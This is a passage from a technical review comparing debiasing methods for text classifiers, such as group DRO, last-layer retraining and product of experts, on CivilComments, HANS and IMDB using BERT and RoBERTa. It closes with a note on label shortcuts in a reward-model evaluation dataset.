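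That reasoning also makes CivilComments' pass and MultiNLI's failure equally doubtful. If K values from BERT and from image networks aren't comparable, a third test that relies on differences in K between text and image benchmarks provides little evidence about either text dataset.

The K of 1.00 may also partly reflect the scarcity of toxic comments, even though K is called "task difficulty due to spurious correlation". Because toxic comments are scarce, weighting by group size gives all the toxic groups more weight. The reweighted model may then predict the worst group better simply because it predicts toxicity more often.

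Bell and colleagues closely followed the procedure of *Change is Hard* but found a different best method on CivilComments. In *Change is Hard*, LISA was best at 73.7%, and group DRO was three points lower. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, group DRO was best at 72.53%. Resampling reached 72.50%, a difference of less than half a comment in a group of 1,260.

### The same methods on different tasks

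Ravuru and Srivastava provide a more direct comparison between text tasks, because they applied the same methods to BERT for both language inference and toxicity. For language inference, they trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. For toxicity, they used the 16 groups of CivilComments.

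| Method | Accuracy on HANS | Worst group, CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| SCER | 59.6% | 67.1% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 64.7% |

The three debiasing methods rank in opposite order on the two tasks, though the two versions of product of experts differ only within the noise. The table omits the best method on CivilComments. Retraining only the last layer reached 71.8% on CivilComments but was no better than standard training on language inference.

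Ravuru and Srivastava explain that shortcuts in language inference involve patterns of syntax spread over three labels, which retraining only the last layer can't easily reweight. Label balance probably matters too. MultiNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label, so retraining on balanced groups has no label shortage to correct, whereas on CivilComments it does.

*Change is Hard* groups datasets by their main kind of imbalance. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 11.9 points where the main problem was scarce labels and 8.1 points where it was a spurious correlation. It brought no improvement where the main problem was rare attributes. A method's average over many datasets therefore depends on which kinds of imbalance they have. Without group labels, DFR had the highest average over the 12 datasets, but six of the other methods beat it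 on CivilComments.

Far fewer results can be compared across papers for film reviews, because each study of IMDB builds its own groups. But Bansal and Sharma ran the same methods on their IMDB ratings and on comments containing "kill". Deleting the feature, subsampling and group DRO had the three highest worst-group accuracies on both, in that order on IMDB and in reverse order on "kill".

These results better support a short list of candidate methods than a single winner. Bell and colleagues likewise found that group DRO and three forms of balancing did consistently well across their benchmarks. The three were resampling, reweighting and CRT, which retrains the last layer on balanced classes.

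### Larger models

Nearly all of these text results come from BERT or similar models, which have around 110 million parameters. Jo and colleagues were still using BERT in October 2026, training it on a single graphics card.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested RoBERTa, which has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained on much more text. With no debiasing, RoBERTa was 74.5% accurate on HANS, compared with 52.4% for BERT, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining overcomes the word-overlap shortcut but doesn't separate identity from toxicity.

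The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. A difference of 3.3 points is no larger than the standard deviation Koh and colleagues found between runs of standard training. The difference also disappeared when Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer, so RoBERTa's features seem to have been at least as useful as BERT's.

The order of the methods on CivilComments was almost the same for the two models. Retraining the last layer came first for both, and the four weakest debiasing methods were in the same order apart from one that moved up:

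| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| SCER | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Retraining the whole network | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 64.7% | 61.8% |

In this one study, switching tasks changed the ranking of methods much more than switching models did. The two models are too similar to show whether the ranking would hold for a much larger model.

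Evidence on the effect of model size is limited. *Change is Hard* compared five language models on its text datasets and found that ordinary BERT was competitive with the others. With photographs, larger and more varied pretraining data consistently raised worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally do better on the worst group, but only when combined with suitable class balancing. Developers shouldn't expect a larger model to fix the problem if they don't also correct for the scarcity of toxic comments.

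Matton and colleagues' experiment with biographies showed that generative language models can learn shortcuts. But neither that study nor Hu's test of general-purpose models as moderators compared debiasing methods such as group DRO, JTT and balancing on toxicity classification.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for possible shortcuts in RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers labeled by preference. Developers use such data to evaluate reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. In the safety category, every answer with an apologetic refusal had the same label, and the odds of that label were 161 times as high with such a refusal as without. In the mathematics category, an instructional opening predicted a preferred answer more strongly than it should have. The experiment did not test any reward models, so it is unknown whether any rely on these correlations.

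Most of the ranked methods also assume a classifier trained on labeled comments. A website that instead asks a general-purpose model whether a comment is toxic has no training comments to reweight and no toxicity layer to retrain. It could still average the model's answers over edited copies of a comment, as Matton and colleagues do, but they haven't tested this on toxicity.
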